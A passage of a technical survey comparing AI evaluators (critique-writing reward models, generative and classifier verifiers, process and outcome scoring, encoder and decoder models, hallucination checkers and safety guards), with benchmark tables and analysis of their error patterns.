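In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept the reward head but had the model write a critique first, which the head then scored together with the prompt and answer. On Meta's Llama 3 models, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion, compared with ordinary reward heads. Accuracy rose in every category, including chat and safety, so the benefit isn't confined to mathematics. Best-of-16 selection on open-ended questions improved less, by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively.

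Different training data may explain part of this. A much larger model, with 405 billion parameters, chose the preferred answer in each training pair and wrote the critiques that the evaluators learned to imitate. An ordinary reward head was trained only on the preferences.

Adding a critique also does not guarantee better accuracy. Ankner and colleagues normally trained the head on critiques that the evaluator had written. When they trained it on the large model's critiques instead, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller evaluator and 3.03 for the larger, which left the smaller one about a point below an ordinary reward head. This is probably because, in use, the head still has to score the evaluator's own critiques, which are weaker than the ones it was trained on.

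Averaging up to 16 critiques helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points. When Ankner and colleagues sorted those questions by answer length, accuracy improved consistently only for answers of one or two sentences, and it declined for longer answers beyond eight critiques. These results fit the theory, in which averaging adds no sequential steps to any one critique.

Critiques can help or hurt an evaluator, depending on their content. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from various models to the preference data for a 7-billion-parameter evaluator. Accuracy on reasoning was 0.545 without critiques, 0.750 with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 0.431 with critiques from a weak chat model. The weak critiques also cut accuracy on safety from 0.600 to 0.388. They raised accuracy on chat from 0.201 to 0.567, but 0.201 is far below chance, so the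 evaluator without critiques was a poor baseline. On a 35-billion-parameter base model, critiques from the same weak chat model did not cause these drops, and accuracy on reasoning rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.739.

### The comparison in the Kimi k1.5 report

A much larger gap appears in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its evaluators had the narrower task of deciding whether the policy's response was correct, given the question and a reference answer. This can be difficult because one answer can take several forms, such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$.

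The developers fine-tuned one evaluator with a reward head and another to reason in writing before its verdict, each on about 800,000 examples. In manual spot checks, the evaluator with the reward head was right about 84.4 percent of the time and the reasoning evaluator 98.5 percent. The developers chose the reasoning evaluator to train the policy.

The two datasets were the same size, but only one contained written reasoning. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the data from that of the extra computation. The extra computation probably matters here, since showing that two expressions are equal often takes several steps of algebra.

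More accurate answer matching doesn't catch faulty reasoning that leads the policy to a correct answer. To address this risk, the developers removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, along with any question that a model could guess correctly within eight attempts without reasoning.

### Four evaluators on shared base models

Lee and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They built outcome and process versions of both a classifier and a generative verifier, and all four evaluators were decoders. The generative process verifier writes a verdict on each step and stops at the first step it judges wrong.

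For mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained evaluators from base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on PRM800K, a public collection of solutions in which people had labeled each step. They tested the evaluators on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level, and on best-of-16 selection.

For other subjects they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 domains, including law, history, health and engineering. The training set had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, and a language model had labeled the steps. The main base model had 14 billion parameters.

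The generative verifiers' training checks came from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, which wrote four per solution before filtering.

In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. The process classifier beat the outcome classifier, and the generative verifiers beat both classifiers. The generative outcome verifier did slightly better than the generative process verifier. On the smaller base model, the outcome classifier selected worse answers than majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

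Across the 14 domains, the ranking changed. This table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the evaluator picks one of 16 solutions, for solutions from five policies. The last column shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct solution among the 16, which is the highest score any evaluator could get.

| Policy | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Process classifier | Generative outcome | Generative process | Any correct |
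|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

The generative outcome verifier was best for every policy, beating the outcome classifier by an average of 3.6 points. The process classifier lost its advantage. Lee and colleagues describe the generative process verifier as not competitive, which is fair for small numbers of candidates. With four candidates, it averaged 60.9 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for the outcome classifier. With 16, it matched both classifiers, and on medical and legal exams both generative verifiers were well ahead of the classifiers.

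On about 14 percent of the questions, the best evaluator, the generative outcome verifier, ranked a wrong solution highest even though at least one of the 16 solutions was correct. Each question had ten options, though, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

The 3.6-point lead can't be attributed to the output form alone. The generative verifier used extra computation by averaging ten checks per solution, and its training checks came from QwQ-32B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest base model. Lee and colleagues also trained evaluators on a single domain at a time, and found that the classifiers lost much more accuracy than the generative verifiers. They attribute this to the generative verifiers making better use of what the base model already knows. But the training checks on legal questions also contained QwQ-32B's legal reasoning, which the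 classifiers never received.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Suppose a solution states that 7 × 8 is 54, then corrects this to 56 and reaches the right answer. An outcome evaluator can pass it, but a process evaluator that uses the lowest step score will fail the solution if it detects the first mistake. Training reinforces this because the usual method treats every step after the first wrong one as wrong too, and leaves those steps out of the training data. The process evaluators therefore had no examples of a successful recovery.

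In ProcessBench, 15.3 percent of the solutions reach the correct answer despite at least one wrong step. Both process evaluators did badly on these. The larger ones did worse than the smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the assumption behind the labels more thoroughly.

Lee and colleagues treat such solutions as recoveries, but the definition also covers solutions that never correct the mistake and reach the right answer by luck. So if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, some of the process evaluators' apparent errors are correct detections of a logical flaw under Gupta and Joshi's distinction.

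The 15.3 percent figure also comes from mathematics, where process evaluators did comparatively well. Recoveries could explain the change in ranking only if they were more common in other domains. Lee and colleagues found longer solutions in those domains, which is consistent with more recoveries, but they had no human step labels to count them.

### How stepwise errors add up

Length causes trouble even when a solution contains no mistakes. Suppose a stepwise judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps, independently of one another, and passes a solution only if every step passes. It then passes a sound solution of $T$ steps with probability $0.98^T$:

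| Steps in a sound solution | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |

If its errors were independent, the judge could reject no more than about 0.4 percent of sound steps and still pass 82 percent of sound 50-step solutions. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, and if most of them fall on a few solutions written in an unusual style, more of the others pass. These errors cause the judge to reject sound solutions, mainly long ones.

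Lee and colleagues proved a more general result about scores. Let $\Delta$ be the logarithm of the evaluator's score minus the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct. If a process evaluator multiplies its step scores together, $\Delta$ is the sum of the errors on the individual steps. The variances of those errors add up, apart from any cancellation between neighbouring steps, which gives

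$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{process}}^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{outcome}}^2] \le C.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average variance per step. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and $\rho$ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $T$. For a generative process verifier, $\sigma^2$ becomes $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$, because sampling a written check adds noise.

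For example, if step errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the typical error after 10 steps is $0.1\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, so the score is off by a factor of about 1.4. After 50 steps the typical error is 0.71, a factor of about 2.

The half of the theorem that favours outcome evaluators is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the variance of their error stays bounded however long the solution is, which is most of what one would want to prove. Outcome evaluators could become less reliable as solutions grow, too. The theorems also assume that a correct final step implies correct earlier steps. This excludes solutions that recover from an earlier mistake, so the theorems support only the explanation based on accumulated noise.

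The measurements partly agree with the theory. On MMLU-Pro, the process evaluators became considerably less accurate relative to the outcome evaluators as the number of steps rose. Lee and colleagues also correlated average solution length with each evaluator's gain over majority voting across the 14 domains. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative process verifier, −0.058 for the process classifier, 0.316 for the outcome classifier and 0.399 for the generative outcome verifier. With only 14 domains, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant, so only the generative process verifier's correlation is clear evidence of a relationship.

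### Labels and filtering

Moving from mathematics to 14 domains also changed the source of the step labels, from people in PRM800K to a language model in MMLU-Pro. To see how much this matters, Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels at random. This sharply reduced the process classifier's accuracy but affected the generative process verifier much less. When a stronger model relabeled the MMLU-Pro steps, the process classifier gained 1.0 point in best-of-16 selection.

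The outcome labels also changed. In mathematics, a training solution counted as correct only if every step was correct, although the test depended only on the final answer. In the other domains, the training labels also depended on the final answer. The mismatch in mathematics may have hurt the outcome classifier's performance and exaggerated the value of judging steps there.

For the generative process verifier, filtering instead tends to remove long examples from the training data. A written check is kept for outcome training if its single verdict is right, but for process training it has to match the label at every step up to the first error. If a check has an independent 95 percent chance of matching each label, it is kept 60 percent of the time for an error-free 10-step solution and only 8 percent of the time for an error-free 50-step solution.

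Lee and colleagues found this pattern in MMLU-Pro. The outcome filter kept 51.1 percent of the checks and the process filter 28.0 percent. In engineering, where the shift in length was greatest, the process filter kept only 13.5 percent. They measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from each training solution to match the lengths in the test set. It was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 after the outcome filter and 3.1 after the process filter. The generative process verifier gained least over majority voting in the domains with the largest shifts.

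However, a looser filter that kept 45.5 percent of the checks and reduced the distance to 2.0 raised best-of-16 accuracy only from 64.3 to 64.8 percent. The generative outcome verifier scored 70.0 percent on the same solutions. If the loss of long examples were the main problem, removing a third of the shift should probably have helped more. The rest of the gap may come from stepwise judgment, label errors, or the remaining shift.

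### Whether outcome evaluators use the steps

Recovered solutions all end in the correct answer, so an outcome evaluator could get a perfect score on them without checking any reasoning, either by memorizing the answers or by passing every solution.

Lee and colleagues tested this with what they call shuffled solutions, in which they replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. The accuracy of both outcome evaluators dropped substantially, more for the one with 7 billion parameters than for the one with 1.5 billion. An evaluator that used only the final answer would have given the same verdicts as before, so these evaluators' verdicts depend on the intermediate steps.

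But steps from another solution are easy to spot. An evaluator could notice that the text is incoherent and still miss a wrong sign in an otherwise coherent derivation. The test rules out pure memorization of answers, but it provides little information about whether the evaluator detects subtle logical flaws.

### The cost of a written check

On MMLU-Pro, each classifier took 0.0005 seconds per solution. The generative outcome verifier took 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long, and the generative process verifier took 0.0306. The process verifier was faster than the outcome verifier because it stops at the first step it judges wrong.

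The time spent writing out checks could instead go to generating more solutions. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts $N(1+M)$ long texts for $N$ candidates with $M$ written checks each, while a classifier needs only the $N$ candidates. With 16 candidates and ten checks each, written checking takes 176 long texts and a classifier takes 16.

Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. For solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, the outcome classifier reached 64.9 percent with 16 candidates, and the generative outcome verifier reached 63.8 percent with four candidates and 40 checks, so the classifier did better with less text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier stopped improving with more candidates, slipping from 72.5 percent with eight to 72.2 percent with 16, while the generative outcome verifier reached 73.9 percent with four. An extra candidate may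 be correct, but it may also be a wrong solution that the evaluator accepts, and past some point extra candidates can't make up for a weak evaluator.

The count also leaves out differences in compute per word. A 14-billion-parameter evaluator uses much less compute per word to write a check than a 70-billion-parameter policy uses to write a solution. Combining both kinds of scoring in a single evaluator can reduce compute further. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) does this with base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

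### The quality of the written check

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a judge that writes a critique and then a verdict. Training rewarded both a correct verdict and a critique that resembled one written by a person. A comparison model received no reward for the critique.

Rewarding the critique improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. The paper reports an average gain of 3.2 points, but its seven separate scores give an average gain of 1.9. Both models write before judging, so the output form can't explain the gain, which most likely comes from the additional information in the human critiques. Rewarding good critiques even when the verdict was wrong reduced accuracy substantially, so rewarding the critique helped only when the verdict was also correct.

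In hybrid evaluators, one component writes the reasoning and a reward head turns it into a score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) states that researchers know little about how refining the reasoning affects the score, and proposes training both components toward a single objective.

Written checks also have systematic weaknesses. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to solve problems and to check solutions, and the checkers always wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. As problems became harder, the checkers rejected correct solutions more often, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. One plausible reason is that a checker often works through the problem itself and is more likely to make a mistake when the problem is hard.

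False accepts depended more on which model had written the solution, because the checkers missed more of strong models' errors. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter solutions, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 shrank by 75.7 percent, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to remove. A generative verifier that catches most of a policy's mistakes early in training may therefore catch a smaller share as the policy improves.

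## Encoder classifiers against decoders on preference, factual support and safety

The evaluators compared so far were all decoders. Comparing encoders with decoders fairly is harder, because an encoder evaluator usually has fewer than a billion parameters and is trained for one narrow job, while the decoder may have 10 or 100 times as many parameters and much broader training. The results also depend on whether the evaluator chooses between two answers, checks an answer against a source or filters out harmful content.

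### Choosing the better of two answers

Pan built encoder evaluators called TinyRM from ModernBERT, with 150 or 400 million parameters. The table lists their RewardBench accuracy alongside that of three other models.

| Evaluator | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, one specialist per domain | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, one specialist per domain | 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
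| TinyRM, a single model for all domains | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Older encoder (OpenAssistant DeBERTa) | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 decoder (SteerLM) | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not public | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The larger specialist did slightly better than a decoder 175 times its size on reasoning, but it made about one and a half times as many mistakes on safety and about twice as many on chat.

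The fill-in-the-blank format keeps the encoder close to its pretraining task. For an instruction $x$, answers $y_0$ and $y_1$ and a masked token $m$, training minimizes

$$L = -\log P(m = \text{number of the preferred answer} \mid x, y_0, y_1).$$

This format may have worked better because it reuses the layer that was already trained to predict words during pretraining, while a classification head starts from random weights. Pan did not test this explanation.

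The format also makes the task easier, because the encoder reads both answers together. If two replies about a headache differ only in the dose, it can compare "1 gram" with "2 grams" directly, whereas a reward head scores each reply alone. Some of TinyRM's accuracy may come from the format rather than the encoder. A decoder could use the same format, but Pan did not train one that way. The format is also awkward for training a policy, since it produces a choice rather than a score. Covering every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, while a reward head needs 16 scores.

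The specialists also had the advantage of seeing data from only one domain, with a matching instruction such as "Which response is safer?". When Pan trained a single 400-million-parameter model on all the data, the average fell by 10.8 points, below that of the 150-million-parameter specialists. Reasoning fell most, by 14.5 points, perhaps partly because the single model was trained without DoRA, a method that adjusts a model's weights through small added matrices. The reasoning specialists used DoRA, and Pan found that it improved reasoning considerably. Averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good general model either. The 70-billion-parameter decoder covered all three domains with one set of weights. A developer using specialists to train a policy would have to decide which one should score each answer, and would need all of them for the headache reply, which contains a dangerous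 dose, a bad inference and flattery.

The older DeBERTa model shows that findings about one encoder may not hold for others. It is as large as the best TinyRM models, but it scored 38.5 on reasoning, where guessing would give 50. It ranked the wrong solution above the right one more often than not, so a policy trained on its scores would learn to make those mistakes. On chat, it beat the TinyRM specialist by four points. The two encoders differ in base model, training pairs and format, and Pan's results don't show how much each difference affected the scores.

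Pan suspects that TinyRM is weak on chat because its base model, unlike most decoders, had no conversational training. Training the specialist for one pass over a set of conversations raised its chat score from 78.8 to 83.9, which closed almost half the gap to the 70-billion-parameter decoder without changing the architecture.

Pan used a version of the main training set whose makers had removed overlaps with RewardBench, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the scores. But the benchmark and the decoder at the top of the table both date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how small encoders would perform against the evaluators of 2026.

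### Checking a claim against a source

Researchers have long used encoders for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. The same method can check an answer against a document. The encoder receives the document and the answer as one input, so two-way attention can use each to interpret the other, and a classification layer then gives a probability for each label.

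Suppose the source is a paracetamol leaflet with the sentence "Adults should take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours." The claim that 2 grams every four hours is safe contradicts the leaflet. The claim that pharmacies sold paracetamol in the 1950s is true, but the leaflet neither supports nor contradicts it, so a source checker should mark it as unsupported.

For a long answer, a developer can split the answer into claims $c$ and the source into passages $s_j$, and then compute

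$$\text{support}(c) = \max_j P(\text{follows} \mid s_j, c), \qquad \text{score} = \min_c \text{support}(c).$$

If three claims have support of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08, the answer scores 0.08, and the developer can see which claim caused the low score. However, this procedure can underrate a claim that rests on two passages together, because either passage alone may give it little support.

When an evaluator checks a claim against world knowledge without a source, it can rely only on what its base model learned in pretraining, so it can't detect errors about facts the model didn't learn. A source checker needs to know much less, but it accepts false claims that match errors in its source. If the leaflet misprinted the limit as 14 grams, even a perfect source checker would accept the overdose.

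### Encoders and decoders pretrained on the same text

The matched models of Weller and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of architecture. On MNLI, a natural language inference task, the 400-million-parameter encoder was 91.3 percent accurate and the decoder of the same size was 88.2 percent accurate, so the encoder made about a quarter fewer mistakes. Data, layers and size cannot explain this gap, because they were the same within each pair. Even the 150-million-parameter encoder, at 89.2 percent, beat the 400-million-parameter decoder.

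However, the encoders and decoders differed in both attention and pretraining task. When Weller and colleagues trained the finished decoders as encoders on another 50 billion tokens, their MNLI accuracy changed little. Late conversion is therefore no substitute for pretraining as an encoder, but the experiment doesn't show whether attention or predicting masked words made the original difference. MNLI also uses short passages, while a real source may run to many pages.

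In the same pairs, the decoders were far ahead at answering trivia questions. That lead may not reflect greater world knowledge, because Weller and colleagues had the encoders write their answers by filling in masked tokens one after another at the end of the text, which encoders are not pretrained to do. On multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 and the decoder 33.6. Weller and colleagues also turned the 1-billion-parameter encoder into a decoder by further training. It scored 37.0 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, against 27.0 for the ordinary decoder, but 18.9 against 32.0 on grade-school mathematics, where the model has to write out a solution.

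The multiple-choice results are more relevant to an evaluator that outputs a label, because it selects from fixed options rather than generating text. They don't suggest that encoders of this size store fewer facts than decoders. But the models tested were far smaller than most evaluators, and the ordinary decoder's MMLU score was barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

Pretraining can also matter when the architecture stays the same. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) further trained copies of an encoder on the same biomedical text with the same amount of computation. One copy filled in masked words throughout. The other spent most of the training predicting the next word with one-way attention, then returned to masked words and two-way attention. On eight French biomedical tasks, the detour raised the smaller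 model's average score from 58.9 to 61.6 and the larger model's from 63.0 to 64.2. On English tasks, where the original model had probably already seen similar text, the gain was less than one point.

One of Touchent and de la Clergerie's tests resembles source checking. They inserted an invented medical fact into a document, froze the encoder, and trained a simple classifier to detect whether the fact was present from the vector at the first token. The classifier was right 51.6 percent of the time with the ordinary encoder, barely above chance, and 62.2 percent of the time after the detour. With the ordinary encoder, accuracy fell from 57 percent for documents of 512 tokens to 43 percent for documents of 8,192. The detour helped most when the fact was in the middle of the document. They suggest that masked-word training gives a direct signal only at the masked positions, whereas next-word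 training gives one at every position.

The test is harsher than real use, because a real source checker has the claim in its input and can look for it in the source, and a developer would fine-tune the whole encoder. But the results suggest that an encoder can easily lose a single detail when it compresses a long document into one vector. Splitting the source into passages avoids much of this.

### Which factual errors a direct verdict misses

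The types of error an evaluator makes matter more to a policy than its average score does. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of labels and return a probability for each. They compared these with GPT-6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, which they asked for a verdict without an explanation. Liu and colleagues do not identify any of the five decision models as an encoder, so the results are evidence about direct verdicts, not two-way attention.

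The table shows the percentage of errors each missed and the percentage of responses without the error that each flagged. The decision model is Perplexity's, which was the most accurate of the five on four of the study's five broad error types.

| Type of error | Decision model: missed | Decision model: wrongly flagged | GPT-6 Sol: missed | GPT-6 Sol: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the supplied source contradicts or doesn't support | 31 | 3 | 6 | 29 |
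| Claim that contradicts known facts | 41 | 6 | 28 | 12 |
| Invented fact | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Contradiction within a document | 45 | 5 | 31 | 13 |
| Contradiction between reasoning steps | 58 | 7 | 63 | 7 |
| Broken instruction | 41 | 17 | 14 | 28 |

On source checking, the decision model and GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed responses a model catches and the share of sound responses it passes. But the decision model missed five times as many errors as GPT-6 Sol, which raised about nine times as many false alarms.

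If a policy receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, these two profiles give it the same average incentive to produce sound answers rather than flawed ones. With the decision model, sound answers would receive 0.97 on average and flawed ones 0.32. With GPT-6 Sol, they would receive 0.71 and 0.06. The difference is 0.65 for both because it always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

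The averages hide how much the decision model's detection rate depended on the number of unsupported passages. It caught 96 percent of responses with three or more but only 57 percent of those with one, while GPT-6 Sol caught 91 percent of those with one. If the decision model scored a policy's answers, the gap would be about 0.93 for responses with three or more unsupported passages and 0.54 for those with one, so the policy would have a weaker incentive to remove its last unsupported claim than to avoid several. The decision model also caught only 42 percent of the responses whose unsupported claims human annotators had marked solely as subtle, compared with 71 percent of the others.

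The contrast between false and invented facts is less reliable than it appears in the table. In that test set, an older model had planted one error in each response, and invented facts were much easier to catch than false ones. In a second set, where language models had made the errors on their own, the decision model missed 56 percent of responses with invented or overstated facts and 28 percent of those with false ones. How an error arose may therefore affect detection as much as its type does.

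Both models missed most contradictions between reasoning steps. The labels for that test also cover generally incoherent reasoning, which may have made it harder. Since neither model wrote out a check, the result doesn't show what a generative verifier would have found.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, ran the same decoders with and without written reasoning before the verdict, and found that reasoning raised overall accuracy at checking answers against a source. But accuracy still varied widely with the kind of question. A fine-tuned decoder with 8 billion parameters, writing out its reasoning, was 95.7 percent accurate on questions about COVID-19 research, 69.9 percent on company finances and 65.7 percent on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic with numbers from a passage. Claims that have to be worked out from a source,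 because it doesn't state them directly, seem to remain difficult even for evaluators that reason in writing.

To detect omissions, an evaluator has to check in the opposite direction, from the source to the answer, because every claim in a summary can follow from the source even when the summary leaves out the most important point. Liu and colleagues told their evaluators to pass responses that merely omit details, so their source-checking results don't measure how well evaluators detect omissions. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), evaluators fine-tuned to classify errors in the summaries were worse at detecting removed content than other kinds of error.

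### Safety filters with and without reasoning

Safety filters, often called guards, come in all the designs under discussion. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained several on the same 127,465 conversations, each of which had both a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. One version of each decoder learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned only the verdict. The scores are F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that belong to the target class) and recall $R$ (the share of that class that the guard flags):

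$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Na averaged F1 over three tasks, which were detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Base model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 (encoder and decoder combined) | 0.22 billion | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (encoder) | 0.40 billion | not applicable | 82.90 |

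On the Llama base, reasoning made no difference. Other developers had released a guard with the same number of parameters, trained on the same conversations with reasoning and a more elaborate method. It scored 82.05, and their 3-billion-parameter version scored 82.50. The encoder scored slightly higher than both.

The comparison between encoder and decoder is weaker than the comparison within the decoder. The encoder, ModernBERT, had newer pretraining, as Na acknowledges, and Na updated all of its weights while adapting the decoder only through small added matrices. Either difference could explain the encoder's 1.5-point lead. The experiment does show that a small encoder can match larger reasoning guards on these tests.

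Na argues that the reasoning merely justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na sampled new chains of reasoning for the same inputs and took a majority vote, only 5.08 percent of the verdicts changed. This result is ambiguous, because reasoning that reliably led to the right answer would also produce the same verdict each time. Na tested the claim more directly by training a simple classifier on the model's hidden state at the verdict and applying it to earlier states. The classifier's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

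Chegini and colleagues found a different pattern in individual cases when they interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For harmless inputs that the guards wrongly flagged, this probability rose steadily as the reasoning went on. For one harmless input, it rose from 9 percent to 99 percent. An average over all inputs can stay flat even when the probability changes a lot in such cases.

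The two studies also differ on accuracy. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same corpus that Na used, and found that reasoning improved accuracy. The larger model may have made better use of the reasoning, or the results may differ because accuracy counts harmless content correctly passed and F1 does not. Neither study found gains close to the large ones from written checks in mathematics. Theory gives no reason to expect such gains, because most decisions about harmful content need little calculation.

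An average can also depend on how the researchers weight the tests. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) weights each test set by its size. On text responses, a guard with 2 billion parameters that outputs only a label had the best average, ahead of reasoning guards with 3 billion. It led on the two largest sets, which supply about two thirds of the text responses, while the reasoning guards were narrowly ahead on the three smaller ones.

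### Guards that must rarely raise a false alarm

Most messages to a public chatbot are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms blocks many people. Developers can raise a guard's flagging threshold until it flags no more than 1 percent of harmless messages, then measure the share of harmful ones it still catches. The reasoning guards did badly by this measure. Na's encoder caught 44.8 percent of harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1 percent. Chegini and colleagues removed the difference in architecture by comparing two modes of one fine-tuned base model, which caught 40.0 percent without reasoning and 13.8 percent with it.

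Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. At that setting, the guard blocks about 9,900 harmless messages with or without reasoning. It stops 4,000 of the harmful messages without reasoning and 1,380 with it.

This happens because a guard that has written an argument that a message is dangerous usually gives "unsafe" a probability close to 1, whether the argument is right or wrong. If 5 percent of harmless messages score above 0.99, a threshold high enough to exclude most of them also excludes most of the harmful messages, whose scores lie in the same narrow range. A guard that answers without reasoning first produces more moderate scores, and its mistakes tend to be less confident. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the advantages of each.

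This weakness matters less in training a policy, which depends on score differences between answers and not on a strict threshold. But if a guard scores every reply in a group near 1, the small differences may be mostly noise, and dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge them.

Na also tested robustness to wrong labels. With 30 percent of the training labels flipped, the encoder's F1 fell by about 2.5 points, to 80.56. A T5 guard without reasoning lost almost twice as much. Na did not test a reasoning guard this way, so the results don't show whether encoders tolerate label errors better than guards that reason.

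### Harm missed and harmless content flagged

F1 doesn't show whether a guard's errors are mostly harmful responses it missed or harmless ones it flagged. Jeon and colleagues report each evaluator's precision, the share of harmful responses it missed and the share of all responses it flagged, which is enough to calculate the share of harmless responses it flagged. The encoders they tested come from Weller and colleagues' matched suite.

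| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 150 million parameters | 42% | 2% |
| Encoder, 400 million parameters | 15% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 (fine-tuned decoder) | 55% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (fine-tuned decoder, 12 billion) | 66% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a safety prompt | 1% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the SorryBench prompt | 11% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the AILuminate prompt | 21% | 1% |

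Both encoders compared well with the fine-tuned decoders. The smaller encoder flagged about as many harmless responses as Llama Guard 4 and missed far fewer harmful ones. The two best prompted judges did better than either encoder, though one may have benefited from using the grading method of a benchmark that supplied most of the test items.

The larger encoder's big apparent advantage over the smaller one in finding harm probably comes from a difference in threshold. Given a random harmful response and a random harmless one, the smaller encoder scores the harmful one higher 93.9 percent of the time, and the larger encoder does so 92.9 percent of the time. They rank responses about equally well, but the larger one flags more of them. A developer could adjust either encoder's balance between missed harm and false alarms by changing the threshold, without retraining it.

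The figures depend on uncertain labels. Jeon and colleagues state that the test labels describe the prompts, not the responses. But their results imply that only about 5 percent of the test items count as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with benchmarks made up largely of prompts that invite harm. The table is therefore better evidence of how the evaluators differ than of how much real harm each would miss. It also does not isolate the effect of architecture, because Jeon and colleagues did not train the matched suite's decoders of 150 and 400 million parameters as guards.

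*GLiGuard* comes closer to equal training data. Its encoder learned from the same collection of labeled conversations as WildGuard, a decoder with 7 billion parameters, plus some extra labels for types of harm. The averages are almost equal, at 87.7 for the encoder and 88.0 for the decoder on prompts, and 82.7 and 82.4 on responses. Individual test sets differ far more:

| Test set of responses | GLiGuard (encoder) | WildGuard (decoder) |
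|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | 81.1 | 84.4 |
| XSTest | 74.3 | 94.7 |

The company that built GLiGuard ran this comparison, and it may mix two measures. *GLiGuard* describes all the scores as F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. Na lists the same four scores for WildGuard but describes them as F1 on the harmful class alone. If Na's description is right, the columns are not directly comparable, and the encoder's 20-point lead on SafeRLHF could come partly from the difference in measures.

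A manual review of GLiGuard's errors on prompts also found the weakness suggested by the low score on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The encoder flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as crime, and one about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings as hate. It reacted to words such as "charge" and "punish" without accounting enough for context. It also missed indirectly expressed harm, such as a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent.

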